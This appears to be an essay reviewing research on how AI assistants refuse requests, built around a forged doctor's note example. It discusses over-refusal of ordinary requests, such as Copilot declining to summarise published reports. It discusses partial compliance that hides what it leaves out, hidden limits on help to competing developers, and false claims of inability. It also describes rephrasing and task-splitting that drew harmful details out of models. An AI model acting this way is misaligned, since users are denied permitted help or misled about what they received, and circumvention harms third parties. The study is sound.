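The best evidence on how people react to different amounts of help comes from an experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies to questions that touched on dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy.

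Each question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. One participant might ask about interesting experiments with household chemicals as a science teacher planning lessons. Another would ask exactly the same thing as someone hoping to cause a dangerous reaction. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. Half of them answered the question fully, and the rest used one of four strategies:

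- *Direct refusal.* The chatbot declines and says nothing more.
- *Explained refusal.* It declines and gives a reason.
- *Redirection.* It declines and offers related information.
- *Partial compliance.* It gives general information without usable specifics, and never mentions that it is holding anything back.

Each strategy received 480 ratings. Participants rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating for a full answer, then how much each strategy raised or lowered the rating.

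| Rating | Full answer | Direct refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5.38 | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfied | 5.52 | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Ethically appropriate | 5.96 | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Transparent | 5.35 | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Would use again | 5.49 | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
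| Frustrated | 2.30 | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Disturbed | 1.88 | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

Partial compliance, in which the chatbot gave people something without saying "no", reduced the damage by 59% to 84% compared with direct refusal, depending on the rating. Adding a reason or an offer of related information to the refusal also helped, but usually much less.

Overall, the imagined motive accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how helpful people found the replies and almost none of the variation in the other ratings. How well the reply matched expectations accounted for far more, as much as 73% for satisfaction. That figure may be too high, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction together, and anyone who liked a reply probably rated it higher on both.

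In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants with a malicious motive found a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate, and 0.7 points more satisfying, than participants with an innocent motive did. Satisfaction with partial compliance was practically the same in both groups. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to a refusal. The comparisons given here come from adding up the published coefficients for each group. The coefficients for motive mean little by themselves, because in this design a refused malicious request always counted as correctly handled and a refused innocent one never did. People may accept a flat "no" more readily when they know that they have asked for something they shouldn't.

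The questions were also mild. Participants asked how vaccines work, what the benefits of a balanced diet are and which classic jokes have lasted. An assistant that refuses such questions is usually over-refusing, and the participants assigned a bad motive were only imagining it. The results therefore apply best to ambiguous requests, where the assistant cannot tell why the user wants the answer. The paper recommends partial compliance for these requests.

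### Why models seldom did this

Zheng and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the study's own questions and on 440 more openly harmful ones. The models used partial compliance less than the other kinds of refusal, and least of all when the prompt included a malicious motive. Partial compliance was just as uncommon among the newer models Li and colleagues studied.

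Training may be one cause. Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, which scores replies so that the assistant learns to produce ones that score well. Zheng and colleagues tested six models that score replies, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals, and several ranked direct refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. The rankings also differed between models, and two models ranked full answers to harmful questions above refusals whatever the motive.

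Zheng and colleagues treat the low scores as a gap between what training rewards and what users want. That is partly right, but the partial replies in the experiment were deliberately vague and concealed that they were incomplete, and a vague answer usually deserves a low score. A fairer test would score partial replies that give specific information and state what they can't provide.

### Safe-completion training

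OpenAI has trained its models to give answers closer to that description since GPT-5. Its older method taught a model to judge the request, then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how much the response could depend on phrasing. OpenAI's o3 gave complete technical figures for setting off a firework compound from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise. When asked for the same figures more bluntly, o3 replied only that it couldn't help.

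Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a sensitive prompt, attaches its written policy for that topic, and has a model consult the policy before answering.
2. The model chooses between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.
3. A judging model helps to filter out unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the remaining ones with the policy text taken out of the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory.
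4. The new model then practises on more prompts. Reward models score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety, *s*, and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and the reward is *h* × *s*.

A response can help directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by giving a clear reason for the refusal or a useful alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that", might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that includes a reason and some safe guidance might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to avoid both forbidden detail and bare refusals. Minor breaches of policy lower the safety score less than serious ones.

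OpenAI changed the policy as well as the training. The old policy forbade anything resembling advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The newer one forbids replies that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A model may now give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not a working procedure. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

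Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the safety method, and they also compared o3 with GPT-5. In the smaller model, safe completion made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Among the safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by ten on malicious ones, although the two models differ in many other ways.

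The gain in helpfulness comes partly from the scale itself. A hard refusal scored 1 by definition, safety education scored 2, and a concrete alternative scored 3, so a model that stopped giving hard refusals was bound to score higher. The human ratings are more persuasive because OpenAI did not show the reviewers its policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers found the safe-completion version of the smaller model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the refusal-trained replies as safe. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the controlled comparison is a strong design, and the result agrees with Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which used different participants and milder questions.

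### Leaks, silence and approval

A partial answer can still provide harmful information. Anthropic found in testing that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused an explicit request and then gave related practical details. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described specifically how to inject more safely. Such replies, mostly about illegal drugs, largely explain why Fable 5.1 alone scored almost two points below Opus 5 on harmful requests. People can also combine partial answers into something harmful. Outside testers split hacking tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four sessions they ended up with a working attack, though only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

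A model that refuses harmful requests outright still gives the user everything when it fails to recognise a request as harmful, as o3 did with the firework compound. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, Yuan and colleagues found that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Anthropic adds that its own grading is deliberately strict and flagged many replies that discouraged drug use. With the chat product's instructions in place, Fable 5.1 handled 99.5% of harmful requests safely. Partial compliance looks defensible when the danger lies in the details, but it looks like a poor choice when a general outline already gives a wrongdoer most of what they need.

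Another worry is that users may not notice what the assistant has left out. Zheng and colleagues' participants evidently noticed little, since they rated partial replies only 1.3 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.2 points for direct refusals. They also rated partial compliance the most transparent of the four strategies, although it was the only one that hid that it was withholding something, so transparency ratings are clearly no guide to whether an assistant is being open.

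Hidden withholding has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how well it would help people develop competing AI models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Willison (2026) drew attention to the disclosure of these limits in a 319-page document. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the damage would spread well beyond the 0.03% of queries affected, because anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning might now suspect sabotage. After an outcry, Anthropic made the limits visible and admitted to "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement Willison quotes from *Wired*.

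When an assistant refuses openly, users at least know to look elsewhere, whereas they have no reason to try another assistant if it leaves material out of a summary without telling them. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise published reports on the use of AI in the war in Gaza, citing "blocked content". El Touny thought this looked more like censorship than protection, but could take the same reports to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which all summarised them.

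The remedy is for the assistant to say what it has left out. GPT-5's reply about the firework compound first stated which details it would not provide and why, then gave general guidance. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, is likewise meant to keep the refusal explicit while adding an explanation and constructive help. This openness may reduce goodwill somewhat. None of these studies compared announced with unannounced partial compliance, so developers whose assistants announce the omission should not count on the full benefit that Zheng and colleagues measured. However, OpenAI's reviewers preferred safe completions, which suggests that much of the benefit remains.

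The most basic objection is that approval does not measure safety. Zheng and colleagues' participants liked full answers best whatever motive they were imagining, so a developer who simply followed their ratings would stop refusing altogether. Yuan and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score, so a reply with a safety score of 0 earns no reward however much users would like it. If the scores were added, a dangerous answer could still earn a high reward by being very helpful. A developer can similarly use approval only to choose between replies that have already passed a separate safety check. This approach is only as safe as the check, and neither users' ratings nor a low refusal rate will reveal whether the check is too lax.

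### The forged note

When a user asks for a forged doctor's note, partial compliance would mean providing only the harmless parts, and such a note has almost none. Even a template with the clinic and signature left blank would let the user complete the forgery in a minute. Under OpenAI's test, the template would materially lower the barrier, so the assistant should decline the whole note.

The assistant should decline the forgery but not the whole subject. The user may also want to know what employers usually accept as proof of a short illness, or whether a clinic will write a note after the patient has recovered. Refusing these ordinary questions because the user first asked for a forgery would be over-refusal.

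A user who objects that it is absurd to demand a doctor's note for one day of flu may well be right, and the assistant can agree and help to challenge the rule. But a bad rule doesn't make it acceptable to put a doctor's name to an examination that never happened. Pattison and colleagues screened forgery out of their test cases because it gives a model a legitimate reason to refuse, whether or not the rule is fair.

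## Where to put the "no"

An assistant can open its reply with the refusal, or lead up to it with a reason or a kind word. People usually lead up to it. According to the traditional account in conversation analysis, they also hesitate first, so the asker can tell from the silence alone that a refusal is coming.

### How long people wait

Kendrick and Torreira tested that account on their 195 telephone responses, and it only partly held up. They timed the gap between the end of each request, offer or invitation and the first word of the response. The most common gap was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and refusals. Refusals outnumbered acceptances only among responses that began after about 700 milliseconds, by 18 to 11 when calculated from the published percentages. A listener who took every silence that long for a "no" would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

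Shorter gaps predicted the wording of a response better than they predicted the answer. About three quarters of the responses that began within 300 ms had a plain format, compared with about a quarter of those that began between 450 and 600 ms.

| Response | Most common gap before the first word |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | About −50 ms (the speaker starts before the other has finished) |
| Plain acceptance | 275 ms |
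| Other refusals, mostly softened | 325 ms |
| Qualified acceptance | 500 ms |

Much of the delay in a typical refusal is sounds and small words. When Kendrick and Torreira timed each response to its first substantive word, skipping any "well" or "um", the most common gap was about 300 ms for acceptances and 600 ms for refusals. People who decline tend to start on time, but with a breath or a "well" before the answer. That "well" is also a stronger clue to a refusal than silence is, since 78% of the responses that opened with it were refusals. A written reply can also delay its answer with opening words, even though it cannot contain a silence.

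Listeners seem to have a similar threshold. When Roberts and Francis varied the pause before a speaker agreed to a request, people rated the speaker as about equally willing for pauses up to 700 ms, and as clearly less willing for pauses of 800 ms or more.

Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No… How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, looked for the same expectation in brain activity. They played 32 listeners 120 requests, offers, proposals and invitations from real Dutch telephone calls and recorded their brain waves. Each recording was followed by a gap of either 300 or 1,000 ms and then a spliced-in "yes" or "no". They measured the N400, a dip in voltage about 400 ms after a word begins, which is larger when the word fits its context badly. After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After the long gap the difference disappeared,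 so a full second of silence had made "no" unsurprising without making "yes" surprising.

A second, later brain response was stronger for "no" after both gaps. Bögels and colleagues think it reflects the extra work of registering a social rebuff. If they are right, a pause makes a refusal less unexpected but no more welcome. The evidence for this is weaker. Every refusal in the experiment was a bare "no", which is unusually rude, and "yes" was at least five times as common as "no" in the recordings, so the listeners may have been reacting to the rarer word instead. They were also overhearing strangers rather than being refused themselves.

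The pattern also appears in text messages, where the delays are longer. *Dispreferred responses when texting* (Rendle-Short, 2015) examined 329 exchanges and found that replies to requests and invitations were much more likely to be refusals if they took more than a minute.

### Why an assistant's response time is no guide

The speed of an assistant's reply has little to do with whether it will help, so a user who has waited ten seconds may still get what they asked for. Speed depends on the model, the length of the answer, how long the model reasons first and how busy the servers are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?* that answers of the same length from the same model took very different times to arrive when the provider was congested.

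The delay before a chatbot's reply also doesn't give the user a chance to back down the way a pause in conversation can. The user has already sent the message and usually just waits.

Users mostly interpret a chatbot's delay in terms of effort or performance. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot whose answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful. Many participants took a delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some who waited longest became frustrated or wondered whether it was reliable. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), where the chatbot displayed its "thinking", users also read the time as effort. On the telephone, by contrast, people take a long gap as a sign that the other person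 is reluctant.

Older research encouraged designers to slow chatbots down. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes an experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues in which delays matched to the complexity of the messages made a chatbot seem more human and users more satisfied. Later results are less favourable. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that delays reduced people's trust and their willingness to continue. Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Slower answers did not get detectably more votes, and each doubling of the first wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points.

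All these studies concern answers, so they can't show how a delay affects a refusal, but they give developers no good reason to add a delay. An artificial pause would make users wait, and they would probably take it for computation anyway.

However, people may like a reply less if it appears instantly. The French website sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of letting it unfold on the screen. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it unfolded and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. A stock refusal that appears instantly may look just as unconsidered.

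### The dispute over "just say no"

An assistant cannot pause meaningfully, so it can delay a refusal only by putting other words first. Whether it should do so is similar to an old argument about how people should refuse.

Assertiveness courses and programmes to prevent date rape have long taught a plain "no". Kitzinger and Frith quote a 1987 handbook, *The Assertive Woman*, which recommends a simple "no" without excuses or justifications. Some courses teach people to keep repeating the word. People who give this advice worry that a gentle refusal invites persuasion. One writer warns that a man may take "Not now, can't we wait?" to mean that the woman needs "a little more urging".

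Kitzinger and Frith answer that saying "no" isn't always enough to refuse, because a hearer can treat the word as a formality. This is why the courses also teach a firm tone and eye contact. People also recognise refusals that don't contain the word. In a study they cite of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen, parents often refused without saying "no" and relied on the usual delays, softening and reasons. A weak enough "yes" can also count as a refusal. In one telephone call, a speaker asks a friend to ring somebody that night, gets a faint "yeah", and responds with "please".

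On this view, a man who carries on after an indirect refusal has normally understood it and doesn't like it. Kitzinger and Frith therefore think that insisting that women say "no" does harm, because it requires young women to speak in a way that others find rude and lets a man claim that he misunderstood any other kind of refusal.

*Subsequent versions of invitations, offers, requests, and proposals* (Davidson, 1984) examines what askers do after a hesitation. They often try again with a better version. One host says, "Well you can both stay", hears nothing for four tenths of a second, and adds that there is plenty of room. The host has guessed at an obstacle and removed it. Hesitation can also make an asker give up. In another example that Kitzinger and Frith reproduce, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and supplies the answer, "Probably not".

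Davidson's examples suggest that both sides are partly right. The host with the spare room understands that a refusal is likely, as Kitzinger and Frith would expect, and starts persuading for that reason, as those who teach the courses fear.

### Both positions applied to an assistant

Much of Kitzinger and Frith's objection to the plain "no" is moral, and that part does not apply to AI assistants. An assistant feels no embarrassment at being blunt, and a developer who makes the assistant's refusals clearer is not blaming a victim for someone else's conduct.

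Their claim about understanding only partly applies to assistants. A host who hears "I don't think I can make it this morning" knows it is a refusal, because people conventionally decline invitations that way. If an assistant writes "I may not be able to help with this note", the user can reasonably take it literally, because assistants sometimes fail at a task and then succeed on a second attempt. Rewording a request can also change the answer, as it did with o3 and the firework compound. Leaving out the "no" altogether is even riskier, since the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment hardly noticed that partial replies withheld anything.

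A hedge such as "I'm not sure this would be appropriate" also encourages the user to offer a better justification, much as the silence on the telephone drew out the offer of a spare room. A user who wants the forged doctor's note might reply that the boss already knows about it. If no justification would change the answer, the hedge has misled the user and prolonged the argument. If one would, the assistant should ask for the missing information directly. A question gives the user the same chance to revise the request as a pause does in conversation, but the user doesn't have to guess what is missing. A plain refusal won't stop a determined user from trying again, but it doesn't suggest that the decision is still open.

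The objection to blunt refusals is that they sound hostile. Kitzinger and Frith cite a 1989 review which found that other people see what trainers regard as healthy assertiveness as aggressive and rude. Kendrick and Torreira interpreted Nan's instant "Oh no" to the carnival invitation as hinting that the caller should have known better than to ask.

These examples combine early refusal with other features, however. Nan's refusal was flat as well as early, and she gave her reason only after a gap. The direct refusals that Zheng and colleagues' participants strongly disliked also lacked a reason. An assistant can refuse in the first few words and still give the reason in the same sentence. The objection that a refusal sounds hostile therefore applies strongly to one given without a reason, and much less to one that comes early.

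### Evidence from letters and e-mails

No experiment appears to have varied where a chatbot puts its "no". The nearest evidence comes from research on business writing, which has produced contradictory advice.

Two Dutch studies support giving the explanation first. *Explanation first* (2011), by Frank Jansen and Daniel Janssen, reports two experiments with letters and e-mails, including refusals of insurance claims and rejections of job applicants. Each version put either the decision or the explanation first. When the explanation came first, readers found the text clearer and more agreeable, thought the writer more competent and empathic, and were more inclined to comply with the decision. *Effects of Directness in Bad-News E-Mails and Voice Mails*, by the same researchers, again found that people valued messages more highly when the explanation preceded the bad news.

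The American scholar Kitty Locker recommended the opposite. Ohio State University's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999) reports that Locker gave 886 students a letter refusing them credit at a furniture store, and 663 others a rejection from a graduate school. Some letters began with the refusal and others with a "buffer", a neutral or pleasant sentence that delays it. Locker concluded that buffers may annoy readers, who "can usually see right through" them, and advised writers to refuse at the start and give a specific reason. Quartz's *The best thing to do when giving bad news* describes a study with similar results. Its 145 participants preferred direct messages to ones with long preambles, even for a cancer diagnosis, but liked a very short opening statement in the most sensitive situations, such as a dismissal.

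The results conflict less than the advice does, because the researchers put different things in front of the refusal. A buffer delays the answer without telling readers anything, whereas an explanation gives them part of what they need. Other Dutch experiments support this distinction. *Quantity versus quality* (Janssen and Jansen, 2013) reports that in the pair's earlier tests of several ways of being polite in bad-news letters, only giving reasons improved readers' evaluations; the others had no effect. An assistant that puts something before the "no" should therefore give the reason rather than a compliment or a general remark.

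It is still doubtful that the Dutch advantage would hold in a chat. Unlike a chat user, a rejected claimant can't reword the claim and get a new decision ten seconds later, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether the order of a refusal affects how persistently people try again. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a forty-word explanation also delays the answer by ten seconds, far longer than people normally hesitate in conversation. A user who wants to know whether the assistant will help may well skip the explanation or take it for a lecture.

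People listening to a voice assistant cannot skip ahead, which is another reason to keep any preface short. Spoken hesitation has mixed effects. The Dutch study *Uw reservering is eh komen te vervallen* ("Your reservation has, er, been cancelled") found that adding an "eh" to voicemails containing bad news made listeners judge the speaker more favourably as someone to deal with but less favourably as a professional communicator. A synthetic "er" would also imply a reluctance that the assistant may not have.

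### Two orders for the forged note

Here are two ways to refuse the user who wants a doctor's note for a missed shift. They differ only in the order of their content.

An assistant that puts the refusal first might write, "I won't write this note, because it would tell your employer that a doctor examined you, when none did. I can help you write to your manager about the missed shift."

A refusal that gives the reason first could read, "This note would tell your employer that a doctor examined you, and none did, so I won't write it. I can help you write to your manager about the missed shift."

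If the refusal comes first, a user who stops reading after five words still knows the answer, and the opening doesn't suggest that the assistant is undecided. Giving the reason immediately afterwards should remove most of the rudeness of a bare refusal. The drawback is that a user annoyed by the "no" may read the reason less fairly.

The Dutch experiments suggest that giving the reason first could make the refusal easier to accept and the assistant seem more considerate. But the user already knows that no doctor examined them. Being told this before getting an answer may feel like an accusation, and a longer version would sound preachy. The opening could also briefly mislead the user, since an assistant that was going to write the note and add a warning might begin the same way.

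When someone asks for a forgery, the refusal should come first, because they will hardly be surprised by it and need little preparation. Li and colleagues found that models already do this, explaining first in only about 3% of refusals. Explaining first is more useful when the user has no idea that anything is wrong. For example, a user might have seen a doctor, lost the note, and asked the assistant to recreate it with the signature. Locker found that students who were surprised by a rejection reacted worst, and a short opening such as "Only the clinic can issue a signed copy" might lessen the surprise. The "no" still comes in the first sentence when the reason is this short, so the order probably matters less than keeping any explanation before it brief.

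In both versions the offer of help comes last. The Association for Psychological Science's *GM and the Science of Burying Bad News* describes an experiment in which people received good and bad news about themselves. Those who heard the bad news first ended up in a better mood and less worried than those who heard it last, but they were also less ready to act and more likely to choose a mindless task over a video on self-improvement. For the assistant, the better mood is probably worth more than the readiness to act, because a disappointed user could easily act by trying again to get the note.

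The refusal should also come early when the assistant grants part of a request. If the user asks for the forged note and a message to the manager together, the assistant should decline the note before it writes the message. A business-writing textbook from the Canadian library consortium CAUL-CBUA warns that some readers miss buried bad news. A user who copies the message and closes the window might not discover until later that there is no note.

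## Giving a reason

The assistant needs to give a reason, whether before or after the "no". People usually say they are unable to help rather than unwilling, as Ann did when she said she had to stay near the phone. Kitzinger and Frith explain this habit by its "no blame" quality. Such a reason protects the speaker as well as the invitation, because few people blame someone for something they could not help.

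### Cause and control

Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, connect giving a reason to attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain events. The theory sorts causes by whether they are inside or outside a person and whether the person could control them. In 1987, the psychologist Bernard Weiner and colleagues found that "My car broke down" and a pair of broken legs were both good excuses, meaning they tended not to make people angry, while "I didn't want to go" was a bad one. The car is an external cause and the broken legs are an internal one, but the speaker could control neither, so lack of control seems to matter more than where the cause lies.

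Fang and Zhao asked 100 Chinese university students to refuse eight imaginary requests in writing, including a friend's request for a loan and a boss's request that the student spend six months in Xinjiang. The instructions did not mention reasons, but the students gave 777 of them.

| Where the cause lies | Could the speaker control it? | Example | Share of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the speaker | No | Social anxiety, for a student asked to help run an event | 36% |
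| Outside the speaker | No | "My mother has been unwell recently" | 28% |
| Inside the speaker | Yes | "I want to use it myself" | 19% |
| Unclear | Unclear | "I'm busy" | 17% |
| Outside the speaker | Yes | A boss has fixed the speaker's leave, but the speaker could move it | None |

Almost two thirds of the reasons described something beyond the student's control. The researchers invented the example in the last row because no student gave a reason of that kind. They suggest that such a reason would amount to saying "I could help, but I won't".

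Speakers can choose between these causes even when the facts are much the same. When asked to lend lecture notes to a classmate, one student said the notes were needed for revision that day, which is a choice. Another claimed to have taken incomplete notes, which nobody could now change. A third said there were no notes because the teacher had covered nothing important that week.

The students' reasons also varied with their relationship to the person asking. Among the 63 students who gave a reason in every scenario, own-choice reasons made up a third of those given to strangers and unfamiliar neighbours, but only 5% of those given to bosses. The stranger asked to borrow a phone, while the boss asked for overtime or a long trip, so the relationship may not explain the whole gap. Still, an assistant's relationship with its user is more like one between strangers than one between friends, and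 people seem more willing to tell a stranger that they simply don't want to do something.

Fang and Zhao's results show what students consider a proper reason, not what they would say aloud. The researchers also picked scenarios likely to produce explanations. None of the eight requests was for anything wrong. Only 11 of the 777 reasons mentioned a risk and 25 appealed to a right, usually under labour law, so the study provides little evidence about refusing a request because it would harm somebody.

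### Four options for an assistant

An assistant can refuse without giving a reason, which holds nobody responsible and leaves the user to guess why. Otherwise it can attribute the refusal to its own limits (inability), its developers' rules (policy) or the request itself (ethics). Li and colleagues separate policy from ethics even though developers base many of their rules on ethics. An assistant that cites a policy presents the limit as imposed by someone else, whereas one that gives an ethical reason presents the judgement as its own.

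Current models nearly always give an ethical reason. Under attribution theory this seems a poor choice, because a speaker who refuses on principle could have decided otherwise. However, Weiner's example of a bad excuse was a mere preference, and the theory's examples don't show that people would resent someone who won't help a friend cheat as much as someone who won't lend notes because they want an easy evening. Giving an ethical reason does have a drawback that saying "I didn't want to go" lacks, because it criticizes the other person's request.

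A policy reason, such as "My guidelines don't allow it", can be true and doesn't criticise the user. It resembles the students' appeals to labour law, which Fang and Zhao counted as causes outside the speaker's control. But a labour law binds both employee and boss, whereas an AI company writes its own rules and could change them. Although the assistant can't change the rule, a user who thinks of the assistant and the company as one may hear "I could help, but I won't". A participant in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of how AI might help creative writers by refusing them, wanted "a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable". A policy reason hardly meets that request, because it doesn't explain why the rule exists.

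### How much a reason helps

Zheng and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a refusal if it gave a reason, but each participant rated only eight separate replies. A person who uses an assistant every day gets refusals repeatedly, and may find the reasons less satisfying over time.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and saw an AI's reply to each. Some replies were correct, and others were false answers that the researchers had prompted GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write. One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw either two or four refusals, with or without a reason.

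The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." Some refusals added a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

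Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the benefit was small and not statistically significant when they were frequent. This difference in benefit was itself statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often, but their participants may have tired of a stock phrase rather than of being refused. Those who got two refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while those who got four saw each reason twice in almost the same words. A reason written for the particular question might have kept its value. For a developer, this matters most with users who keep asking for something forbidden. Someone who rewords the request for a doctor's note four times will get four refusals, and repeating one sentence each time will probably do little good. Most other users should be refused less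 often than even the participants who got two refusals, since recent models seldom refuse harmless requests.

Even the most effective reason only partly made up for the refusal. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals in every group that saw both, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues therefore warn that training models on satisfaction ratings may teach them to guess. Participants also rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer.

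Individual refusals did less harm to participants' overall view of the AI. Their final ratings of its warmth, competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the five groups. But people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than one that did. Giving these participants reasons for refusals made no significant difference to their overall rating.

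All these refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" is the kind of reason people give each other, and it does not blame the user for asking. The study therefore supports giving a reason but cannot show whether an ethical reason would be equally welcome. Participants also could not reply, so the ratings measure acceptance, not escalation.

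### Ethical and technical refusals in Chatbot Arena

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) is the largest comparison of refusals on ethical and technical grounds. It uses votes from 49,938 single-question contests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI models and choose the better reply. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels 88% of the time on replies not used in training.

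| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | 33% | 31% | n/a |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Excluding ties, ordinary replies won 52% of their contests, technical refusals 26% and ethical refusals 14%. Pasch suggests that users accept a technical limit as a fact about the system, but take an ethical refusal as a judgement on their intentions and find it paternalistic. The votes cannot confirm this, because nobody asked the voters for their reasons.

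Pasch's categories don't support advising an assistant to blame its own limits whenever it can, because they depend on why the model declined and not only on the reason the user read. The classifier often had to infer the model's reason from the question. When someone asked how to hack a computer and the model answered "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", the reply counted as an ethical refusal, although it gives no reason and uses the language of inability. A reply that gave both ethical and technical grounds also counted as ethical. The 8% figure for ethical refusals therefore includes both replies that gave a reason and replies that didn't.

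The two groups of refusals also responded to different kinds of requests. A typical technical refusal answered a request for the current price of gold, which a competing model without live data could not honestly give either, while a typical ethical refusal withheld something that a competing model could supply. After Pasch's statistical analysis adjusted for which models were competing, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the question, ethical refusals still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and technical refusals by 21. But the analysis did not adjust for what the user had asked, and the reasons were not assigned at random, so it does not show that the reasons themselves caused the difference.

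Another of Pasch's results suggests that ethical language is not the main reason users dislike ethical refusals. Some replies raised a concern but still attempted the task. Compared with ordinary replies, those that raised an ethical concern won 27% of the time, and those that raised a technical concern won 25%. If users mainly objected to hearing about ethics, the replies with ethical concerns should have done worse than the technical ones. Users may resent an ethical refusal mostly because they believe the model could have helped.

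Ethical refusals won 11% of contests when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the question as harmful and 7% when it had not. The tool had flagged only 30% of the questions that drew an ethical refusal, and the rest included jokes and cheating in video games. For questions about illicit activity, which would probably include the forged note, ethical refusals won 15%. Longer ethical refusals also did better. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a gain of nine percentage points, while the length of technical refusals made no significant difference. Pasch didn't separate reasons from other content, so the extra words may have contained offers of help rather than reasons.

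Pasch first published the paper in January 2025, so all the votes are about older models, which explained their refusals less often than current ones do. The size of the penalty has probably changed, though voters would presumably still prefer a model that helps over one that doesn't.

### When "can't" means "won't"

People's blameless reasons are often untrue. The young women in Kitzinger and Frith's discussion groups recommended headaches, tiredness and menstruation as excuses for refusing sex, and presented them as reasons that men would accept, not as the real ones. One explained that pretending to have a period "would stop the boy from blaming you". In Fang and Zhao's imaginary scenario about lecture notes, the students were supposed to take notes seriously, yet two of the three replies described above claimed to have few or incomplete notes. Nobody knows how common such lies are in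 real refusals, because a recording doesn't show whether a reason is true. The recording of Ann's call, for example, doesn't show whether she had placed an advertisement.

Falsely claiming to be unable to help is dishonest, and it also makes for a weak refusal because it tells the user what to fix. A white lie between friends usually does little harm because the hearer seldom acts on it, but users do act on what an assistant tells them about its abilities. If the assistant says it can't write the doctor's note because it has no access to medical records, the user may type in the date, the symptoms and the name of a clinic. The assistant then has to invent another obstacle or admit that the missing records weren't the reason.

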